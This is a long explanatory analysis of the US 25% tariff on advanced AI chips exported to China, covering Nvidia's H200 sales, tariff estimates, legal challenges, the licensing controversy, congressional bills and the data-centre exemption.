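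A company with no Chinese sales to protect may be best placed to challenge the duty. The Texas server maker that exports to Germany could argue that the duty defeats its stated aim. The company would still depend on Nvidia for chips, but it would not need a BIS licence to sell to China. The large bank with a small data centre would also have standing, but its argument would be weaker because discouraging it from buying foreign chips is close to the purpose of Section 232.

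### What refunds would follow

If a court struck down the tariff, CBP would normally owe the importer the duty it had paid ($5 million in the earlier example of 1,000 modules), plus interest. The emergency tariffs suggest that the refund could take a while. The Supreme Court did not address refunds in *Learning Resources* and left CBP and the trade court to work them out, as Open Legal Blog Archive notes. The trade court then ordered refunds for all affected importers, and the government appealed.

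That appeal matters for anyone who pays the chip tariff and waits for somebody else to sue. According to International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)*, the government argues that the trade court cannot order relief for importers who are not in the case. It also argues that once an entry's "liquidation", the final calculation of duty, can no longer be contested, CBP needs a court order for that specific importer to reopen the entry. CBP usually liquidates an entry about ten months after the goods arrive, so chips that entered in March 2026 would be liquidated around January 2027. The importer then has 180 days to protest. The trade court's general time limit for suits of this kind is two years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importers should act to preserve right to refund of Section 232 tariffs* advises companies not to let such rights lapse. An importer can file a protest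 without publicly attacking the president's China policy.

A court might also strike down only part of the tariff. The proclamation provides that if one application is invalid, the rest stays in effect. Judges could end the duty on chips that leave the country and keep it for the few domestic users without an exemption. This would bring the tariff closer to the purpose of Section 232, but the tariff would no longer cover most of the chips it was apparently designed to reach.

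Any refund would go to the importer of record, even if a Chinese customer had covered the duty through a higher price. Customers might then claim the money from the seller, and companies that passed on the emergency tariffs already face that risk. A seller that had listed the $5,000 duty separately on its invoice would struggle to argue that the customer had not paid it.

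## How many chips have been sold to China, and how much tariff has been paid?

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before, but has since stopped selling them. If the customs value of the chips equalled their sale price, the tariff for the two quarters was between $600 million and about $820 million, and Nvidia probably bore all of it. A lower customs value would reduce the tariff in proportion. The total could also be much higher, because about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong in November, far more than those sales can account for.

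### Licences without deliveries

The US government began licensing sales of small amounts of H200 chips to specific Chinese customers in February 2026. It has approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Reuters' reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China then restricted the sales, and Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licences for, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 July. China had also restricted sales of the H20 a year earlier. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. They said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. That complaint applied to the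 H20 but cannot explain why China restricted the H200, which is a full-strength chip.

Chinese officials had also publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, after American legislators proposed mandatory features for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The same suspicion could apply to the H200. A broader motive, according to AsiaOne, is that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more and more computing power.

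Beijing seems to have rationed H200 imports rather than banning them. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

In the six months to 26 July, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. That is less than a tenth of the $4.5 billion it wrote off on the H20 in 2025. The company then started delivering some of the licensed chips. In August it described these deliveries as "a fraction of the allowed shipments" and put them at less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue for the July quarter, which means they were below $890 million, and possibly far below. Nvidia still considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre computing products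 in China.

### $2.4 billion in one quarter

Sales rose sharply over the next three months. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told analysts that sales to China were $2.4 billion in the October quarter. She described the goods as licensed data-centre products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the same quarter, so China contributed about 2.2%.

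That is small for Nvidia but large compared with earlier licensed sales. It is 40 times the roughly $60 million the company earned from the H20 under the August 2025 licences. It also falls within the $2 billion to $5 billion that Kress once thought possible for a single quarter of H20 sales.

The number of chips sold depends on the price. At the $20,000 per module assumed in earlier examples, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 H200s. At $30,000, it would buy 80,000. Either number is roughly compatible with Reuters' account of the deliveries. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, at an average price of $24,000 each. But Reuters reported deliveries of that size to only "several" companies, and some of the chips may have arrived in the July quarter.

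The October figure is also less settled than a normal quarterly result. Nvidia usually files its full report on the day it announces its results, but it had not filed its October report by 5 December, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). The company told regulators that it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, and that senior managers had failed to set the right tone. It planned to file within a five-day extension. Nvidia's independent directors are also investigating possible breaches of export controls.

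None of this is a specific reason to doubt the $2.4 billion, since the weaknesses Dina describes concern senior managers' conduct, including their failure to report relationships. But it does mean that the latest Nvidia filing with a detailed account of the licences and the tariff dates from August, before most of the sales.

### The November halt

On the same call, Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. According to AsiaOne, she did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

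Nvidia also left China out of its revenue forecast for the quarter ending in January, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes. This is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia's outlook for the July quarter also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, and it delivered some H200s anyway. Kress's statement about shipments is much stronger evidence. Her remark that the forecast excluded licensed Hopper products also suggests that Nvidia sold few or none between 25 October and the call.

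One of several plausible reasons for the halt is the change in Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive the week before. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The board might well have been willing to give up 2% of data-centre revenue to avoid more trouble in Washington.

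But Nvidia may have had little reason to ship more chips if hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. It could also have used up some of its licences, which covered only small amounts. Kress's statement fits all of these explanations.

Technopolis News also links the halt to new US export rules, which it dates to 16 November, the day before the call. These are probably the remote-access restrictions BIS issued that week, which do not appear to have changed the January policy on direct sales. If so, H200s bound for approved buyers in China were still eligible for a licence and still subject to the tariff.

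The new rules mainly affect Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Each internet company that bought 10,000 H200s acquired roughly 13 times the computing power at which such rentals now require a licence. By making renting harder, the rules should, if anything, make Chinese companies more eager to buy H200s through the route that incurs the tariff. They are therefore a weak explanation for why Nvidia stopped selling, unless the company took them as a sign that stricter rules were coming.

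Huang was back as chief executive by early December. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him on 2 December as "standing firm" on selling chips to China. The next day he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). His return removes one possible reason for the halt, but there appear to have been no reports by 5 December that shipments had resumed.

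### Estimating the tariff

CBP charges the tariff on customs value, so any estimate depends on how that compares with the sale price. If the two were equal, the tariff on the October quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million. The table also shows two lower cases. If customs value were 60% of the sale price, the tariff would equal 15% of revenue, the share the government sought for the H20. The lowest case sets customs value at 25% of the sale price, which approximates Nvidia importing the chips at the price it pays its contractors. Across Nvidia's whole business, production costs are roughly 25% of revenue, since its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) was 74.8% in the October quarter.

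| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Tariff at 100% of price | Tariff at 60% | Tariff at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2026 | Under $890 million | Under $223 million | Under $134 million | Under $56 million |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $360 million | $150 million |
| Both | $2.4–3.3 billion | $600–823 million | $360–494 million | $150–206 million |

The table leaves out the quarter to 26 April because Nvidia mentions H200 deliveries only after it took the inventory charge, and counts them in July-quarter revenue. Any earlier sales were probably very small.

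The lowest column is a rough floor, not a likely outcome. H200s may cost more to make, relative to their price, than Nvidia's newer products, while Nvidia's reported costs include items such as warranties that would not be part of the price it pays a contractor. CBP could also reject a valuation based on that price, for the reasons discussed earlier. Still, the same sales could have brought the government $600 million or $150 million, depending on a customs question that neither Trump nor BIS addressed when they set up the arrangement.

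The estimate could also be too high because Kress's figure covers licensed Hopper products in general, including some outside the tariff's technical limits, such as the H20 and, based on its published specifications, the H200 NVL. If those products made up a tenth of the October sales, the tariff at full value would be $540 million instead of $600 million.

The estimate may also be off because the importer owes the duty when a chip enters the United States, while Nvidia records the revenue when it sells the chip. Some of the tariff on sales in the October quarter may have been due in the July quarter. The estimate also leaves out any duty that importers paid on chips Nvidia had not sold by 25 October.

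It also covers only Nvidia. AMD's MI325X is subject to the same 25% tariff if it takes the same route, so any such sales to China would add to the total. Customs receipts under code 9903.79.01 would be a more direct measure than either company's sales, but they would also include tariffs on chips re-exported to other countries and on those imported by American users without an exemption.

Even at $600 million, the October tariff would be minor for Nvidia, which made a net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter. It would still be far more than the $9 million that a 15% share of H20 sales would have yielded. Most of that difference arises because Nvidia sold far more H200s than H20s, not because the sale was routed through customs. A 15% share of revenue from the October sales would have produced $360 million.

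### Who bears the cost?

Nvidia had already warned about the cost of the tariff, and in August it reported that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff to our customers" on deliveries up to that point. It may have negotiated better terms for the October quarter, but it had told investors that it did not expect to pass the tariff along on future sales to China either.

The tariff does not have its own line in Nvidia's income statement. The company includes tariffs in its cost of revenue, along with the cost of wafers, memory, assembly and shipping, so the duty reduces gross profit. Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 for $20,000 and it costs $5,000 to make:

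- With no tariff, its gross profit is $15,000, or 75% of the price.
- With a tariff on a customs value of $20,000, it pays $5,000 and keeps $10,000, or 50%.
- With a tariff on a customs value of $5,000, it pays $1,250 and keeps $13,750, or about 69%.

A tariff of 25% on the full price would thus take a third of Nvidia's gross profit on the chip. The remaining gross margin, 50% of the price, would still be higher than most manufacturers earn. Nvidia also had reason to accept worse terms on some of these chips, because it had already taken a charge for H200 stock it did not expect to sell. If it then found a Chinese buyer for one of those chips, even $15,000 after the tariff would be more than it had expected to receive.

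It is less clear why Chinese buyers did not share the cost. They presumably had some bargaining power, since Nvidia had unsold stock and the Chinese government was discouraging them from buying it. Outsiders also cannot easily check Nvidia's claim, because the August filing gives no price for the H200 in China. If Nvidia charged Chinese customers more than others for the same chip, they could be paying part of the tariff through the higher price, even if their invoices did not list it.

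Nvidia's overall gross margin is compatible with either a high or a low customs value, so it can't be used to work out the size of the tariff. If Nvidia bore $600 million in the October quarter, that would have lowered its gross margin by about half a percentage point. The company reported a fall of 0.2 points from the previous quarter, but other costs can move the margin by more than the tariff would. In the July quarter, write-downs of inventory and purchase commitments, less what Nvidia recovered on earlier ones, lowered the margin by 0.8 points.

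Because Nvidia bears the tariff, it could keep any refund with little risk of claims from its Chinese customers if a court struck the tariff down and Nvidia was the importer of record, at least for chips delivered before August. Nvidia's lower profit also supports Vivian Dong's argument that lost tax revenue might give states such as California standing to sue. A $600 million tariff would reduce Nvidia's pre-tax profit by that amount, though California could tax only part of it.

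### Did the Hong Kong stock pay the tariff?

The biggest uncertainty in the total is the stock in Hong Kong. AsiaOne repeats a Reuters report from early November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting to go to mainland China while Beijing withheld approval. AsiaOne's account does not identify the owner or the route the chips took.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the same licensing and testing conditions apply there. If the chips reached Hong Kong lawfully, they should therefore have passed through the United States, and the importer would have owed the tariff even if Beijing never let them into the mainland.

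The tariff on 600,000 chips would be $3 billion at a customs value of $20,000 each, five times the highest estimate for the October quarter. At $5,000 each, it would be $750 million.

This stock of 600,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's disclosures. Its licensed sales to China in the July and October quarters were at most about $3.3 billion, which would buy about 165,000 H200s at $20,000 each. For those sales to cover 600,000 chips, the average price would have to be below $5,500, even without counting the chips that the internet companies had already received. Nvidia also described its licences as covering "small amounts", but 600,000 chips would be 60,000 for each of the ten approved companies. The 50% cap in the licensing rule would also have required Nvidia to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

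Nvidia or one of its partners may still own most of the chips, in which case they would not yet count as sales to Chinese customers. Nvidia's inventory was worth $31.6 billion at the end of July, enough to include 600,000 H200s at a production cost of $5,000 each, or $3 billion. But by then the company had taken a charge of only $0.4 billion for H200s it did not expect to sell. If it owned a stockpile that Beijing was refusing to let in, it would probably have to write off much more, and the write-off should appear in the delayed October report or the one after it.

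The number may also be wrong, or include chips that buyers had ordered but Nvidia had not delivered. Some of the stock may have reached Hong Kong without a licence and without going through American customs, in which case nobody paid the tariff on it. AsiaOne does not suggest this, and chips waiting for Beijing's permission sound more like an official import than a smuggled one. Still, one report is not enough evidence to add $3 billion to the government's tariff revenue. Nvidia's disclosed sales are a better basis for an estimate, and they suggest revenue of several hundred million dollars at most.

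## What do supporters and critics say about charging for chip exports to China?

The public debate is more about whether China should get the chips at all than about the 25% duty. Trump administration officials say the sales keep Chinese companies from relying entirely on Huawei, the Chinese maker of rival AI chips, while the United States holds back its newest chips and collects some money. Critics in both parties object that the duty doesn't make the chips any less dangerous. They also have reason to worry that a government earning money from each sale will approve too many.

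### Competing with Huawei

Trump approved the H200 sales after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to an unnamed person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them. Nellis, Freifeld and Martina reported that officials saw the H200 as a compromise because they believed selling nothing would help Huawei.

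Part of the reasoning is that developers write and tune their programs for a particular company's chips, so a Chinese AI company that stays with Nvidia will find it hard to switch later. The money it spends on Nvidia chips also doesn't help fund Huawei's next design.

Jensen Huang defended the sales before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He argued that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of their technology if the US government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, called that position "totally unacceptable".

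Much depends on whether an H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. If a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei loses a sale and China's total computing power may not change much. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, it loses no sales and China has more chips.

The evidence suggests that many H200s would add to the supply. Companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records cited in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. Applications aren't orders, but companies probably wouldn't have applied to ship so many chips if Huawei had been meeting the demand. Huawei's "comparable" systems don't prove otherwise, because a system can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and its performance doesn't show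 how many Huawei can produce.

Selling H200s to China could help it become self-sufficient if Beijing admits just enough of them to cover a shortage while Huawei expands. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that Chinese chips were already taking over the market when the first H200s arrived in August, and that most of the H200s each buyer was licensed to receive had to stay outside the mainland. Supporters could reply that some dependence on Nvidia is better than none. But it would probably take large, steady sales to keep developers dependent on Nvidia's chips, and the company had one large quarter before it stopped shipping.

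The duty seems to work against the aim of beating Huawei, because it can make American chips more expensive. If Nvidia passed on the whole duty in the earlier example, an H200 would cost $25,000 instead of $20,000. But Nvidia absorbed the duty on deliveries up to August, and Beijing's restrictions seem to have limited sales more than the price did. The duty would matter more in an open market, where it would make it harder for Nvidia to undercut Huawei.

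### What the United States gets in return

There is a reasonable economic case for taking a share of the sales. The government makes H200s scarce in China by limiting licences, which may let Nvidia charge more for them. A duty recovers some of any extra profit that results.

The sums are small for a government, though. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026, according to the same licensing records. If all of them entered the United States at $20,000 each, the duty would be about $4.4 billion, less than 0.1% of annual federal revenue. The duty on the sales Nvidia has disclosed is probably several hundred million dollars at most. The net gain is even smaller because any duty Nvidia bears reduces its taxable profit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a $600 million duty could reduce Nvidia's income tax by up to $126 million.

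Supporters can also point to the testing, for which the chips stop in the United States. Tom's Hardware described this stop as a way for regulators to regain some control over what China receives. Officials can count the chips, compare them with the licence and hold a shipment if something is wrong, though they could do this without charging a duty.

A laboratory test of a chip's memory speed before export can't detect whether the chip is later diverted. Huang told the senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and that this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* notes that he had for years expressed certainty that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing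 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Tracking chips after delivery would address this more directly. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but Huang acknowledged that not all customers or countries would accept it. Chinese buyers seem especially unlikely to accept it, because their government has publicly voiced suspicions about hidden functions in the H20.

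### Are the licensing conditions enough?

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". He was talking mainly about smuggling and remote access, which the tariff does not cover. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also objected to the approved sales. She accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

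The administration bases its security case on keeping Blackwell chips out of China and on the licensing conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented those conditions as security requirements. The administration does not claim that the payment makes the chips safer. Matthew Middleton, a White House spokesman, told Newsweek in December that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". His statement doesn't rule out H200 sales, because the H200 is not one of the most advanced chips.

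Reporting on who received the licences has weakened this defence. A New York Times investigation found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build servers with them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. New Matrix, a Beijing firm approved to assemble servers, had an empty office and ties to the blacklisted Wise Road, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Vetting is supposed to catch details like an empty office, though that alone doesn't prove that a company is a front.

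Another problem is that four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies account for 31% of the approved chips, according to official records. Tencent's approvals covered 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records on 19 November, in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

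Chris McGuire, a former US official who specialises in technology competition with China, told Reuters that this raised doubts about whether the department had done "any serious national security review". The records show only approvals, and none of the approved chips had shipped by May, although McGuire described them as having been sent to China. That discrepancy does not affect his criticism of the review. The January rule excludes military users, so either the Pentagon's list is too broad or the Commerce Department's vetting is too lenient. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

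### How much computing power could China gain?

The risk also depends on the number of chips, and the scale can be estimated from the licensing records. The table assumes that every chip is an H200 SXM, with a TPP of 15,832 and a power draw of 700 watts. It compares their computing power with that of the H20, whose TPP is 2,368.

| Scenario | H200s | Total TPP | Equivalent number of H20s | Power for the chips |
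|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's October-quarter sales, at $20,000–30,000 each | 80,000–120,000 | 1.3–1.9 billion | 0.5–0.8 million | 56–84 megawatts |
| Stock reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 billion | 4.0 million | 420 megawatts |
| All chips approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | 13.9 billion | 5.9 million | 615 megawatts |
| All chips requested by May 2026 | 3.4 million | 53.8 billion | 22.7 million | 2,380 megawatts |

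These rows overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The last two totals are somewhat too low because the approved and requested chips include some of AMD's MI325X, which has about a third more computing power than the H200.

TPP measures peak speed, which matters most for training AI models. When a company runs a finished model, memory speed is often the bottleneck, and the H200's memory is only 20% faster than the H20's. For that work, 879,000 H200s might be worth little more than a million H20s.

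On these assumptions, the approved chips alone would draw as much power as six 100-megawatt data centres, the size used in the tariff's main exemption. That would be a substantial addition for Chinese AI companies. Nvidia disclosed much smaller sales for the October quarter, at most about 14% of the approved number of chips and about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The sales so far therefore seem unlikely to have narrowed the American lead much, but delivering all the approved chips could have a real effect.

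### Does the money influence licensing?

A government that gets 25% of each sale has a financial reason to approve it. Trump came close to saying this about the H20 deal when he described asking Nvidia for money in return for a "release". In the H200 programme, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both recommended the tariff and runs the department that grants the licences.

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, had in recent months pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats these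 claims without independently verifying them and includes no response from Kessler.

The Commerce Department defended its licensing that week in response to the records Mast released, saying its approach followed the January rule, which imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. It did not say whether Kessler overrode other departments. In July Kessler had told the House that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That testimony is consistent with pressure to approve licences, because Chinese restrictions could still have held up deliveries.

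If The Information's account is right, it is good evidence of pressure to approve sales, but it doesn't show that the 25% was the reason. Kessler works for a president who had publicly promised the sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China and spoke to government officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Either the promise or the lobbying could explain the pressure, even if officials had no interest in tariff revenue.

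Some facts suggest that money is not a strong motive. By May the department had approved only about a quarter of the chips companies had asked to ship, although some applications may still have been pending. The duty goes into general federal revenue, so BIS staff gain nothing from it. The government could presumably have earned far more by allowing sales of Blackwell chips to China, which Trump has refused to do.

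Once the government counts on the money, stopping the sales would visibly reduce its revenue, and a president who personally negotiated the percentage may be reluctant to give it up. Because receipts are so small, this incentive may matter more as a precedent for future decisions than for the H200.

### Could other exporters or countries face similar charges?

American companies have some reason to expect more of these arrangements, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the 15% deal a model for others. A company with a sensitive product might reasonably conclude that it should offer the government a share of its revenue when it applies for a licence.

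The effect on allies could be more serious. The United States wants the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines to China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Washington will find it harder to ask a Dutch company to give up those sales for security reasons while it collects 25% on US chip sales to China. The Dutch government could also decide that it prefers a charge to a ban.

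Supporters could answer that other countries don't need an American example to tax exports. Argentina has long taxed its soybean exports. The chip duty is unusual because it is tied to a security licence, and an ally could copy that part without sending anything through a domestic laboratory.

### What has Beijing said?

The Chinese government's clearest recent statement is about American restrictions in general. In July 2026 it denounced a plan in Congress to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

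The Chinese government's view of the 25% charge is hard to establish. Trump said Xi Jinping responded positively to the H200 offer, but he didn't say what Xi thought of the payment. After the H200 announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators had not responded publicly and were said to be reviewing the matter internally. When Mast published the licensing records in November, the Chinese embassy did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about them.

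Beijing has little financial reason to object as long as Nvidia pays the tariff. It is more likely to be bothered by the chips' stop at an American laboratory. Chinese officials who already distrusted the H20 would not be reassured by American inspectors handling the H200s, which could be one reason for China's import restrictions.

### What Congress may do

Republicans and Democrats were both calling for tighter controls before the December hearings. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip exports when he met Xi in September. By early November, senior members of both parties said the allegations about Huang had made the matter more urgent, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). The allegations were that Huang had had an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of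 being a Chinese intelligence asset.

The main result is the set of three bills that Beijing denounced. Congressional leaders plan to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes his as the last approval the plan needed and gives the main terms:

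- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips abroad, either by location or by inventory checks.
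- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

None of these had become law by 5 December, and Congress had yet to release the final text of the defence bill.

As Faisal describes them, the bills would ban sales of Blackwell chips, which neither the 25% duty nor Trump's offer to China covers. They would keep the duty and subject H200 sales to China to a 30-day review rather than banning them outright. The review is a weaker check than H.R. 6875, the House bill that would require Congress to approve each licence, because a sale under review could go ahead if Congress did nothing. The president could normally also veto a resolution to block a licence.

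In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep the Gain AI Act, which would have set similar limits, out of the defence bill. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it.

Trump will face a less friendly Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. He has said he will appear, but the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Senators can ask him then whether the expected revenue influenced the approvals.

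## Will the exemption for US data centres last?

The exemption was still in force in early December 2026, but it may not survive the broader chip tariffs that the Trump administration is preparing. Ending the exemption alone would change little, because the tariff's technical limits already exclude Nvidia's newer chips. Data-centre operators would face a much larger bill if Trump also widened those limits.

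### What became of the review dates

Trump gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US Trade Representative 90 days to update him on the negotiations he ordered in January. On 14 April they reported on talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, and the tariff did not change.

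The 180-day period for reaching agreements ended on 13 July. The White House text allows Trump to take other measures from that date but sets no deadline for doing so, and he did not impose a broader tariff that day. He probably still can, since courts have let presidents extend Section 232 tariffs long after the law's deadlines.

Lutnick also had to update Trump by 1 July on the market for chips used in US data centres, so that Trump could decide whether to modify the tariff. In *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, Stan (2026) wrote on 27 August that this report would determine whether the exemption survives, and that the Commerce Department had not published it. Later coverage of the tariff plans gives no sign of a release. But Trump did not order anyone to publish the update, so Lutnick may have given it to him on time. The instruction also does not mention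 the exemption. Lutnick could have recommended changing the rate or the technical limits, and he was also supposed to tell Trump if the tariff was no longer necessary.

Only Trump can end the exemption, because he wrote it into the proclamation. Lutnick can add exemptions for other uses but has no stated power to withdraw this one. Operators might get very little warning, since the January tariff took effect the day after Trump signed the proclamation.

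### How much trade does the exemption protect?

The data-centre exemption let about $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the United States with almost no tariff in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, an article for the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES. A 25% duty on all of those imports would have come to $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion a year at the same pace.

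The exemption itself saves importers far less than that. The customs category of processing units includes servers with Nvidia's B200s and ordinary servers with no accelerator, neither of which needs the exemption. There doesn't appear to be a published import figure for the few models inside the two performance bands. If they made up 5% of the $143.2 billion, the exemption would have saved importers about $1.8 billion in six months.

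The table shows how the duty on a server would change if Trump altered the exemption, the bands or both.

| Change | H200 server, new 150-megawatt US data centre | B200 server, same data centre | B200 server, a large bank's 20-megawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| Exemption ends, bands stay | 25% | None | None |
| Exemption stays, bands widen to include the B200 | None | None | 25% |
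| Exemption ends and bands widen | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If Trump widened the bands and kept the exemption, it would become much more valuable, but only to the biggest operators. It requires more than 100 megawatts of new load, whereas a traditional data centre needs 5 to 10, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Smaller operators buying B200s would have to find another exemption or pay the tariff.

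### The plan for phase two

In December 2025, Lutnick recommended a broader tariff as phase two, along with an offset programme. Companies that invested in American chip production, or in certain parts of the supply chain, would get better tariff treatment on what they still imported. Trump did not commit to either in January.

On 27 August, Politico reported that the administration was considering duties on products built with chips, including laptops, gaming consoles and data-centre servers. Eight unnamed sources described the talks, according to Tom's Hardware. Commerce officials had indicated privately that the January exemptions for data centres, research, startups and consumer devices might not carry over. They were also discussing a phase-in period, and the framework could still change substantially.

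This would be a much bigger tariff than the present one. The January list does not include the customs codes for laptops and consoles, and importers now owe nothing on most servers.

Four of Politico's sources said Lutnick favoured limiting each company's duty-free chip imports based on how much it had committed to produce in the United States. The administration had agreed on a similar limit with Taiwan in January. Under the terms the Commerce Department announced, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

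Suppose a company is building an American plant that will process 100,000 wafers a year. It could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction, and 150,000 afterwards. Together with the 100,000 from the plant, the company could still supply the American market with 250,000 wafers duty-free, so finishing the plant would not put it at a disadvantage. A company with no American plant would have no allowance.

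How the allowance would work for servers is less clear. TSMC builds the plants, but a cloud company or contract manufacturer may import the finished servers. Nvidia has no plants of its own to earn an allowance. Officials do not appear to have explained whether TSMC could pass its allowance on to those importers. If it could not, American data centres might pay the tariff on servers containing TSMC chips, however much TSMC invested in Arizona.

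Lutnick confirmed the general approach in a television interview on 2 September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), a story from the Yonhap news agency, quotes him promising a policy under which "if you build here, you don't pay". Asked whether he wanted to tie foreign companies' tariff relief to their investment in American chipmaking, he answered, "It's exactly right." He said the model was the administration's treatment of drug companies. Politico had also reported an idea for separate tariff rates and quotas for each country.

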